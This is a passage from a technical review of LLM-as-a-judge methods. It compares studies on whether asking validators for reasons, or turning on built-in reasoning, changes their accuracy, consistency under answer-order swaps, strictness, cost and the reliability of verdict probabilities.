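Chiang and Lee found no significant difference overall between asking for reasons before the rating and asking for them after, and suggested averaging ratings from both orders. If reasons help by guiding the verdict, they should help more when they come first.

Putting the verdict first may make it more stable. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) trained a model to mark essays on several traits, giving each score before its rationale. A version trained to write the rationale first gave more variable scores. The researchers suggest that a rationale written without a score to anchor it may not clearly imply a particular score. This fits the earlier point that writing reasons first adds a second source of chance. But each order was tested with a separately trained model, so the result may not hold when only the prompt changes.

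Some prompts mix up the two orders. One in *BoRP* (2026), a study of methods for scoring conversations, tells the model to formulate a one-sentence rationale and then assign a score "based on that rationale", but requires the output to give the score first and the rationale second. Unless the model has built-in reasoning, it must write the score before it has written any of the rationale.

### Reasons with and without other help

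The amount of guidance already in the prompt may matter more than the order. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5, either directly or after writing feedback. The full prompt contained a reference answer that deserved a 5 and criteria describing each score. Other versions left out the criteria, the reference answer, or both.

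Yamauchi and colleagues used two collections, and GPT-4o scored each answer in them five times. BIGGEN-Bench covers nine kinds of task, including reasoning and tool use, and has human-written criteria. EvalBiasBench contains correct answers alongside biased ones that a good judge should mark down, and GPT-4o also wrote its criteria. In the table, consistency is Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores, and correlation compares their average with human scores. Yamauchi and colleagues report no human correlation for EvalBiasBench.

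| Guidance in the prompt | BIGGEN-Bench consistency: verdict-only / reasons-first | BIGGEN-Bench correlation: verdict-only / reasons-first | EvalBiasBench consistency: verdict-only / reasons-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.912 / 0.908 | 0.664 / 0.666 | 0.855 / 0.865 |
| Reference only | 0.818 / 0.909 | 0.570 / 0.591 | 0.856 / 0.839 |
| Criteria only | 0.910 / 0.921 | 0.641 / 0.638 | 0.647 / 0.869 |
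| Neither | 0.833 / 0.896 | 0.422 / 0.487 | 0.650 / 0.811 |

With full guidance, asking for reasons made almost no difference to consistency or agreement with human scorers. Without criteria, it raised consistency on BIGGEN-Bench from 0.818 back to its original level of 0.909. Removing the criteria also lowered the verdict-only format's correlation with human scores by 0.094, but asking for reasons restored only 0.021 of that. The model apparently applied the same standards from run to run, but not the ones the human scorers used.

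Part of the gain in consistency may come from alpha's correction for chance. If GPT-4o gave most answers similar scores when it had no criteria, alpha would fall even if its scores changed no more often between runs. The difference in measures may also help explain why Li and colleagues, who counted exact repeats of a verdict, found reasons-first output less consistent in every condition they tabulated. They also tested different models, so the measure is probably not the whole explanation.

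Averaging several short verdicts can provide some of the benefit of asking for reasons. Without criteria, a single run at the least random setting had a correlation of 0.507 when the validator gave only a verdict and 0.571 when it gave reasons first. The average of five randomly sampled verdict-only scores reached 0.570. When the reference answer was also missing, averaging closed only half the gap, reaching 0.422 compared with 0.466 for a single reasons-first run. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging verdict-only scores when good criteria are available.

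Yamauchi and colleagues compared the two output formats only on GPT-4o, which limits the practical lesson. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B with and without guidance, and it depended on the guidance more than GPT-4o did. Without criteria or a reference answer, Llama's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.641 to 0.346, even though it was writing reasons.

### Swapping the order of two answers

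*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested whether asking for reasons keeps irrelevant features of a comparison, such as which answer comes first, from affecting a validator's verdicts. Neither experiment above tested this. The paper used SAGE, a test that needs no human labels and has 650 questions with six answers each. A validator compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 in all.

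In the easy version of the test, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they differ less in quality. The hard version resembles a common use of validators, which is to pick the best of several attempts by one model.

Let $y_{ij}$ be the verdict when answer $i$ comes first and answer $j$ second, with 1 meaning that $i$ is better, −1 that $j$ is better and 0 a tie. A consistent validator gives opposite values when the answers change places, so $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$. The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of a question's 15 pairs that break this rule:

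$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[\,y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\,]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A validator that picks the first answer in both orders fails on that pair, as does one that declares a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

The second measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed:

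$$\text{TOV} = \min_{O}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}[\,y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}(O)\,]$$

where $p_{ij}(O)$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies. Suppose a validator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever order the answers come in. It has no intra-pair instability, but no ranking can fit all its preferences. Reversing one of them, in both orders, would fix that, so the violation score is 2.

In practice, the second measure adds little to the first. Every pair that breaks the order-swap rule needs at least one changed verdict, so TOV is always at least 15 times IPI. In the main experiment, that minimum made up 94% or more of TOV for every model on the easy questions, so circular preferences like the one above added little to it.

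In the standard prompt, the researchers asked the model for an explanation and then a verdict. In the comparison prompt, they kept the list of criteria, such as accuracy and depth, but told the model to output only its verdict. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model was inconsistent.

| Model | Easy: reasons-first | Easy: verdict-only | Hard: reasons-first | Hard: verdict-only |
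|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
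| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| Average | 14.7 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

On easy comparisons, 10 of the 13 models were less stable without reasons. Most of the changes were small, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite account for over four-fifths of the rise in average instability. On hard comparisons, seven models were less stable without reasons and six more stable. Three of those six changed by less than 0.7 points, which could easily be chance given how much the scores of two Qwen models varied over ten repeated runs.

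The paper describes the result as widespread degradation and suggests that weaker models depend on reasons while stronger ones can do without them. The figures for hard comparisons only partly support this. Qwen3-30B became much less stable without reasons, but the smaller Qwen3-4B did not change. GPT-4o mini was among the least stable models with reasons and improved by 8.5 points without them. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini were more stable without reasons on both sets, so the effect seems to vary by model in ways that overall ability doesn't predict.

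Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 probably never gave a true verdict-only answer, because they are reasoning models and an instruction not to explain doesn't turn off their built-in reasoning. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro changed so little.

The researchers also had each model score the answers one at a time and checked whether it gave the higher score to the answer it preferred in a direct comparison. Removing reasons lowered this agreement for nine of the 13 models on easy questions but raised it for nine of the 13 on hard questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement on hard questions rose from 32.5% to 40.4%. A developer who needs to separate answers of similar quality therefore can't assume that asking for reasons will make a validator's scores match its preferences more often.

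None of these figures measures accuracy in either format. Less stable models also made more errors on the questions with trusted labels, but this relationship may not hold when one model switches format, since a validator that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on both stability measures regardless of its accuracy.

### Binary checks

Many validators are used to give a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) tested on a small scale whether asking for an explanation affects such verdicts. Three models compared 100 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with reference answers. The standard prompt asked for "True" or "False" and a brief explanation, and a stricter prompt allowed only "True" or "False".

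Agreement with the majority of three human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, hardly changed. With and without the explanation, kappa was 0.72 and 0.71 for Mistral 7B, 0.68 and 0.69 for GPT-3.5, and 0.77 and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 70B. On 100 items, Llama's difference amounts to about three verdicts. A third prompt dropped the request for an explanation without restricting the output, and kappa fell to between 0.58 and 0.66. Chiang and Lee found the reverse with free text, so their result about restricting the output doesn't hold for every model and task.

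Badshah and Sajjad also repeated the check that asked for an explanation five times at a temperature of 0. The verdicts stayed the same, but the explanations varied. The prompt mentioned the verdict before the explanation, and if the models answered in that order, the explanations could not have affected the verdicts.

In a much larger experiment, *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small open models a question, the correct answer and a solution written by one of two other models. Each validator judged whether the solution was right, either in one word or after reasoning step by step. Each made 64,824 judgments per format, on maths, science and general questions from eight collections. The researchers compared 13 models in both formats, but they also switched on built-in reasoning for the five Qwen3 models. For the other eight, shown here, they changed only the prompt and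 output limit.

| Model | Verdict-only accuracy | Reasons-first accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 65.5% | +22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 73.9% | 79.9% | +6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.7% | 76.9% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.8% | 81.8% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% | −3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2% | 87.6% | −0.6 |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 87.2% | −2.4 |

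Asking for reasons made four of the eight models more accurate and the other four less accurate. The three models that were most accurate without reasons all got worse with them, while four of the other five improved. Unreadable verdicts explain little of this, since every model except Llama 3.2 1B gave a readable verdict more than 99% of the time in both formats.

The effect of asking for reasons also differed by subject, which the averages don't show. Eight of the 13 models judged maths solutions more accurately with one-word verdicts, and eight judged solutions to general questions more accurately with reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, judged 95.9% of maths solutions correctly in one word but only 58.7% of solutions to general questions. Laddha and colleagues argue that maths answers are easy to check by matching a number or symbol, whereas general questions need common sense. But the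 prompt already contained the correct answer, so some of the difficulty with general questions may have been in working out which option the solution had chosen.

The scoring method could also explain the maths result. The labels depended only on the final answer, and the one-word prompt told the validator to look only at that answer. A validator that works through the whole solution may reject it for a faulty step, which the test would count as an error whenever the final answer was right.

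Accuracy alone is also a weak measure here because most of the solutions were correct. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the two models that wrote the solutions got 95% and 82% right. A validator that approved everything would have been about 89% accurate on it, so overall accuracy can't show whether asking for reasons made these validators better at finding mistakes or just more likely to approve.

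Laddha and colleagues also tested how much accuracy changed when they added one of six instructions, such as to be strict or lenient. For Phi-4-mini, the gap between the best and worst instruction was 1.1 points with one-word verdicts and 11.7 points with reasons. The instruction to be strict lowered its accuracy by 11.9 points when it reasoned first. The gap also widened for Phi-4, from 0.6 to 1.4 points, but narrowed for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.5 to 6.2 points. So Chiang and Lee's finding that explained ratings withstand changes of wording does not always hold. The extra instructions in Chiang and Lee's study had little to do with how to score, whereas "be strict" bears directly on the verdict, and a model that reasons at length has more chance to act on it.

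### Do reasons stand in for missing criteria?

If asking for reasons helps mainly by making criteria explicit, it should help when criteria are missing and do little when good ones are present. The results on BIGGEN-Bench fit this pattern closely, since removing the criteria gave asking for reasons an advantage, but removing the reference answer did not.

The results on EvalBiasBench were the opposite. When GPT-4o had a reference answer but no criteria, reasons slightly lowered its consistency, from 0.856 to 0.839. When it had criteria but no reference answer, reasons raised its consistency from 0.647 to 0.869. Criteria describing what deserves a low score are of limited use to a validator that doesn't know the right answer, and writing reasons may help it work that answer out. On this evidence, reasons can substitute for either a missing reference answer or missing criteria, depending on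 which the task needs.

Chiang and Lee's results are harder to fit. All their prompts defined the quality to be rated, yet asking for an explanation still raised most correlations. On SummEval, adding more detailed evaluation steps to the score-only prompt raised the average correlation only from 0.35 to 0.39, while asking for reasons before the score raised it to 0.52. The definitions may have been too general to settle particular scores. In that case the added steps should have helped more, although Chiang and Lee observe that these steps often just paraphrased the instructions.

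Missing criteria also don't explain the large gains for some small models in Laddha's experiment, where the prompt supplied the correct answer and the verdict was simply right or wrong. Qwen2.5 7B gained 9 points, which suggests that it needed more steps to use the information it already had.

SAGE provides the most direct test of whether unstated criteria cause instability. The researchers suspected that models applied different standards depending on which two answers they were comparing, so they had a model write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. On the hard questions, this reduced intra-pair instability by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%. The average instability of the 13 models on hard questions was only about 5% lower with reasons than without. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but a fixed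 rubric could plausibly help more, since reasons written afresh for each pair can introduce new criteria each time.

A rubric that the validator writes for itself can still be wrong. The BIGGEN-Bench results show that a model can become consistent without agreeing much more with people. Reading the model's reasons won't necessarily reveal the problem. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, a separate model read only the judges' reasons and inferred which verdict they supported. When a judge disagreed with the human label, the separate model still inferred the judge's verdict about 66% of the time.

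More recent models also agree less when they get less guidance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a test in which three models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 with full guidance, 0.57 without the official marking rules, and 0.47 without the model answer. This suggests that capable models apply different standards when they have to supply their own. However, the experiment did not vary the request for reasons, and it measured agreement between different models, not between repeated runs of one model.

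Developers can combine criteria and reasons by asking for a finding on each criterion. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compared six prompts for deciding whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. One asked only for a verdict, and another asked for general step-by-step reasoning. The prompt that did best on the development data required the model to fill in a table, criterion by criterion, before combining the findings into a verdict. The researchers chose the prompt using that same data, so its lead may be smaller on new patients.

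## Experiments that switch built-in reasoning on, off or down

Experimenters can switch built-in reasoning on or off without changing the prompt, which rules out wording as the cause of any difference. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, so built-in reasoning should help a model reach the correct answer more than an explanation written on request does. Some providers hide this reasoning or show only a summary, though they still charge for it.

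Some models also let operators choose a lower effort level or cut the reasoning short after a set number of tokens. Turning built-in reasoning off may not remove reasoning altogether, because the model can still work through the problem in its visible answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), subtitled "LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To", analyses more than 570,000 outputs from models such as Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.4.

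### Small models with reasoning on and off

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers with a label for the better one. It has four categories: ordinary chat, chat where the differences are subtle ("Chat Hard"), safety, and reasoning. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The researchers also tried to help the models without built-in reasoning, for instance by adding a rubric, worked examples, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the accuracies for the 4B model, with the computation each setup needed relative to the plain prompt:

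| Setup | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.11% | 60.09% | 84.19% | 77.06% | 1.0 |
| Reasoning on | 96.09% | 78.78% | 87.70% | 96.08% | 1.8 |
| Off, three runs combined | 96.09% | 61.73% | 84.46% | 77.77% | 3.0 |
| Off, with rubric | 93.16% | 68.86% | 95.34% | 78.52% | 1.3 |
| Off, with reference answer | 95.11% | 70.34% | 90.00% | 85.65% | 1.4 |
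| Off, with seven examples | 94.27% | 69.41% | 91.69% | 79.15% | 8.2 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points, with most of the gain in the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories. Combining three runs without reasoning took more computation and gained less than one point, so the model probably made most of its errors repeatedly rather than by chance.

The changes in individual verdicts also suggest a real improvement. On Chat Hard, switching reasoning on changed 22.5% of verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On the Reasoning category, it corrected 16.6% and made 1.7% wrong. On ordinary chat, it corrected 2.7% and made 1.8% wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

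Verdicts also became more stable. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, swapping the two answers left the 4B model's preference unchanged 83.36% of the time without reasoning and 91.27% with it. Reasoning also made the model less sensitive to most irrelevant additions, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. One exception was a sentence naming the supposed author of an answer, such as ChatGPT or a human expert. With that addition, reasoning lowered consistency on Chat Hard from 85.68% to 83.69%. All these tests alter the prompt, so they don't measure how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run twice.

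The accuracy and swap figures together show whether reasoning merely removed the model's preference for one position. A pair whose verdict reverses with the order is right once and wrong once, so it counts as half right. With accuracy $A$ and swap consistency $C$, the share of pairs the model got wrong in both orders is

$$\frac{1 + C}{2} - A$$

That share fell from about 26% to 11% on Chat Hard and from about 11% to 2% on Reasoning. These estimates are rough because the researchers measured consistency on a sample, but they suggest that reasoning corrected many stable errors as well as unstable ones.

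In this experiment, the 4B model was probably still explaining its verdicts with reasoning off. The paper's estimates of computation imply that it wrote text between a fifth and a third as long as its prompt, while a bare verdict would take only a few tokens. If so, the 10.5 points measure what long built-in reasoning adds to a short stated explanation, and a verdict-only baseline might have done worse.

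The sampling temperature was also slightly lower with reasoning on (0.6, compared with 0.7 with it off), and the reasoning mode sampled from a wider pool of likely tokens. These settings follow the developer's recommendations, and neither difference seems large enough to explain a gain of 19 points.

Turning reasoning on did little for the smallest model on difficult material. The 0.6B model improved by about 19 points in both the Chat and Reasoning categories, but only from 44.52% to 46.60% on Chat Hard and from 47.77% to 48.11% on Safety. Jayarao and colleagues point out that these scores are worse than guessing. Formatting may explain part of the shortfall, since 7.0% of the model's Chat Hard outputs and 4.3% of its Safety outputs had no usable verdict with reasoning on. If those counted as errors, the model was right on almost exactly half of the verdicts it gave.

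A safety rubric also did better than reasoning. The 4B model scored 95.34% on Safety with the rubric and 87.70% with reasoning alone. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalized refusing harmless requests, criteria that a model cannot work out just by thinking longer. Jayarao and colleagues describe the rubric's advantage as consistent across model sizes, but the 0.6B model scored 43.99% with the rubric, below its score with reasoning. They report no results for reasoning combined with a rubric or a reference answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether combining them would improve accuracy further.

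The gains carried over to other languages. On a 20% sample of a multilingual version of the test, the 4B model's average accuracy rose from 75.57% to 84.45%. Accuracy rose in all 23 languages, from 5 points in simplified Chinese to 13 points in Persian.

### Ten recent models at low and medium effort

An experiment from October 2026 found almost no effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions were correct. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions on many subjects, and each prompt supplied the verified answer. Each model used three prompts of different lengths at low and medium reasoning effort, for 60 setups in all.

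Accuracy averaged 96.5% at medium reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort, and 2.0% of verdicts switched between the two settings. The rate rose to 13.5% on the 47 items that Vaugrante and Hagendorff classed as ambiguous because fewer than 90% of the setups agreed. GPT-5.6 Terra lost the most accuracy at low effort, one percentage point, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.6 points.

Both settings reason, so this experiment tests the effect of reducing reasoning, not removing it. It also leaves little room for an effect to appear, because the labels came partly from the validators. Where at least 90% of the setups agreed, the majority verdict became the label, and the researchers resolved the other items by hand. All 60 setups agreed on 429 items, so none of them could be counted as wrong there. A mistake shared by nearly every setup would count as correct, and if extra reasoning let a few setups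 avoid it, their correct verdicts would count as errors. Such mistakes are probably rare when the verified answer is in the prompt, but the design cannot detect them.

Random variation may explain all the switches. If each run had a 1% chance of flipping its verdict on an item, two runs of the same setup would disagree on about 2% of items. A chance of about 7% would account for the switches on ambiguous items. Each setup judged each item only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of effort from random variation between runs at the same effort level.

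### From no reasoning to maximum effort

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of settings on a much longer task. It used three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest) at six effort levels. The validator reads the record of an AI agent operating a computer, which can include hundreds of screenshots. For each step, it decides which part of the task the agent was attempting (the "subgoal"), whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. People had labelled each step for all four.

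The scores below are macro-F1, which combines the share of each label's cases that the validator finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct. Every label gets equal weight, so a validator that always chooses the most common label scores badly. "Overall" is the average score across the four decisions.

| Effort | Sol: overall | Sol: completion | Sol: feasibility | Terra: overall | Luna: overall |
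|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 71.0 |
| Low | 78.4 | 86.8 | 65.9 | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| Medium | 80.1 | 91.3 | 64.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| High | 81.5 | 93.3 | 65.8 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Extra high | 82.0 | 93.8 | 65.3 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| Maximum | 82.0 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 80.9 | 75.7 |

All three models scored higher overall at maximum effort than with no reasoning, but the levels in between affected them differently. Sol gained most between no reasoning and the lowest effort level. Terra did better with no reasoning than at low, medium or high effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small reasoning allowance may cut the model's thinking short. Low effort added only about 650 output tokens to Terra's judgment of a whole task, or roughly 70 for each subgoal. The table has no repeated runs, however, so differences of a point or less between neighbouring levels could be noise.

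*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) also found that a little reasoning may not help. It set hard limits on how many tokens the model Qwen3.5-4B could use to reason before choosing between fixed answers. Up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain, because the model used them to restate the task. Accuracy rose steadily beyond 512 tokens and reached 94.8% at 4,096, with most of the improvement on questions that needed several steps. Low token limits also failed to help the safety classifiers in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026).

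More reasoning effort also seems to improve stability, though perhaps not by much. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* ran its order-swap test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model with three effort levels. Consistency improved from low to high effort, but the researchers call the improvement "minor" and got a larger one by using a fixed rubric for each question.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models with reasoning on and off. Agreement between the models hardly changed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reasoning also made verdicts more consistent across demographic groups in three of the five models and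 did not make them less consistent in any.

### Changes in strictness

Sol's feasibility scores fell as its reasoning effort rose because it became less likely to mark cases as infeasible. Human annotators marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. Even if all those flags were correct, Sol would have caught at most about a third of the infeasible cases at maximum effort, compared with up to 63% without reasoning. A developer who wanted a validator to catch impossible steps would have made it worse by raising its effort, although its overall score improved.

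In other experiments, reasoning made a model stricter. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model decided 34 fictional cases. With no past cases in the prompt, it approved 54.4% of them with reasoning off and 25.0% with it on. When the prompt included past cases, their recorded outcomes shifted the approval rate by 55.1 points without reasoning and 37.5 with it. The paper cautions that part of this reduction may come from the lower starting rate rather than greater resistance to precedent. The output limits also differed, at 300 tokens with reasoning off and 16,000 with it on.

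Total error counts can hide such shifts. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, Qwen 3.8 27B made 49 errors at medium effort and only slightly more, 56, at low effort. But the wrong answers it passed fell from 38 to 28, while the correct answers it rejected rose from 11 to 28. Anyone who changes a validator's effort setting therefore needs to recheck its true positive and true negative rates, because a pass threshold chosen at one setting may be wrong at another.

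### Do the results conflict?

Model size doesn't explain the differences between these experiments well. It could explain why there was a 10-point gain on RewardBench and none on Humanity's Last Exam, since a 4B model has far more room to improve than GPT-5.5. But average gains were about 10 points at all three Qwen sizes, though on different categories. In the computer-use experiment, the largest model gained the most from maximum effort, at 7.2 points compared with 3.7 for Terra and 4.7 for Luna.

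Differences between the tasks explain more. Humanity's Last Exam is hard to answer, but a validator that already has the verified answer only needs to decide whether two answers match. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiments, giving a reference answer to a validator without built-in reasoning provided 55% of the improvement that reasoning brought on Chat Hard and 45% on Reasoning. Validators of computer use had no reference answer and had to follow long sequences of actions. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' early finding that writing out steps helps most on problems with several steps.

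The results also depend on which effort settings are compared. Moving from low to medium effort, the change Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, raised overall scores on the computer-use task by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. Most of the gains came from other parts of the effort range. The experiment on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore good evidence for using low effort when the validator has the answer, but it doesn't support turning reasoning off or using low effort when the validator must work out the answer itself.

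Some errors may not depend on the amount of reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On 5,003 judgments from nine collections, one decision model was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in 4 of 27 comparisons, and the other in 5. Running the LLM judges at high effort changed the counts but not the conclusions. When a decision model was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions may explain the models' common tendency to score lower than people did. Longer reasoning would not reveal a convention that the prompt leaves out.

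*Who judges the judges?* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI systems for compliance, contradicts Jayarao and colleagues more directly. It reports that switching reasoning on did not improve accuracy on a checklist and made the model more likely to return malformed or incomplete JSON, a structured data format. Reasoning may have less to add on a checklist because the task is already broken into explicit questions. The effect on formatting depends on the model. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, reasoning raised the share of unusable outputs on the Reasoning category from 7.5% to 13.9% for the 0.6B model but lowered it from 0.7% to 0.1% for the 4B model.

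### What reasoning costs per verdict

The increase in computation depends mainly on how much the validator has to read. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, computation averaged 1.8 times the baseline, ranging from about 1.5 times on Chat to 2.5 times on Reasoning. These ratios understate the difference in price when a provider charges more for output than for input. The costs that Wang and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.6 Sol is priced at about $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that five-to-one ratio, the price on Reasoning would be about 4.8 times the baseline.

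Reasoning adds relatively little to the cost of judging a very long input. Judging one computer-use task with Sol cost about $0.62 without reasoning and $0.82 at maximum effort, or 32% more, because most of the money went on reading screenshots. For a short input, the percentage increase can be many times larger. Suppose the chatbot's interest-rate reply and its source document take up 300 tokens. At Sol's prices, a five-token verdict would cost about 0.13 cents, and adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning would raise that to 2.1 cents, or 16 times as much.

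The amount of reasoning varies widely between models, even when the setting has the same name. In the comparison of moral verdicts, Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per call with reasoning switched on, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. A developer can't tell from the setting alone how much the reasoning will cost or whether different models will benefit similarly.

Adding reasoning to a smaller model can still cost less than using a larger one. Luna at maximum effort scored 75.7 overall on the computer-use task, slightly above Sol with no reasoning, at about a twelfth of the cost. In live applications, time may be a tighter limit than cost. Rao and Callison-Burch found that GPT-5.6 Luna took about 30 times as long as one of the decision models to complete the same judgments, though the two also differed in how many requests they needed and how many ran at once.

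Jayarao and colleagues suggest using the faster mode for easy cases and reasoning for difficult ones, which requires recognizing the difficult ones in advance. One could run each comparison in both orders without reasoning, then switch reasoning on if the verdict reverses. On Chat Hard, this would have selected about 27% of pairs for reasoning but missed the roughly 26% that the model got wrong in both orders.

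## What reasons do to the validator's confidence

Verdict probabilities could also show which cases need more checking. The model computes them anyway, so a developer could recheck an "unsupported" verdict with a probability of 0.55 and accept one with a probability of 0.99. This works only if the probability indicates how likely the verdict is to be wrong, or at least how likely it is to change on another run. Asking for reasons can make the probability a worse guide to both.

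### Reading the probabilities

To measure the probability of a verdict, an experimenter has to know where in the text it will appear. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fixed the position by ending the prompt with the start of a structured answer, cut off where the verdict belongs. They then measured the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. For the reasons-first format, they let the model finish its reasons before adding the same unfinished answer.

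A developer who keeps only the word the model writes loses most of this information. A thousand one-word verdicts can be sorted into two groups, but they don't show which 50 are the most doubtful. The developer may not have access to all of the information, though. *Auditing the Judge* examines one commercial interface that reports only the 20 most likely tokens, so a verdict spelled in an unusual way may be missing from the list.

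Scores lose information in a similar way. Suppose a validator rates two answers from 1 to 5 and gives the possible scores these probabilities:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| Answer B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

The most likely score is the one a developer gets by reading the output at a temperature of 0, and here it produces a tie. The mean weights each score by its probability:

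$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s} s\,P(s)$$

A validator's scores sometimes contradict its own direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* attributes many of these contradictions to using only the most likely score, because very different score distributions can share the same one. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) later found in *JudgeMoE* that scoring with the whole distribution usually beats using the single score the validator outputs.

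### Why a confident run can be an unstable one

Suppose that, without reasons, a validator gives "valid" a probability of 0.60. When it writes reasons first, 60% of runs follow a line of argument that ends with "valid" at 0.98, and the other 40% follow one that ends with "valid" at 0.02. The overall chance of "valid" is

$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.596$$

This is almost the same as before, yet every single run now looks nearly certain.

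Counting "valid" as 1 and "invalid" as 0, the variance of a verdict that comes out "valid" with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. It splits into two parts, where $p_r$ is the probability of "valid" after reasons $r$:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_r(1-p_r)\right]}_{\text{within lines}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_r)}_{\text{between lines}}$$

The first part is the doubt that remains after the model writes its reasons. The second part comes from the randomness in which reasons it writes.

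| | Verdict-only | Reasons-first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "valid" visible in one run | 0.60 | 0.98 or 0.02 |
| Variance within lines | 0.240 | 0.020 |
| Variance between lines | 0 | 0.221 |
| Total variance | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 48.0% | 48.2% |

Asking for reasons has not made this validator more stable, but it has made about 92% of the variance impossible to see in a single run. A developer who sees a confidence of 0.98 and concludes that a second run would give the same verdict is wrong two times in five.

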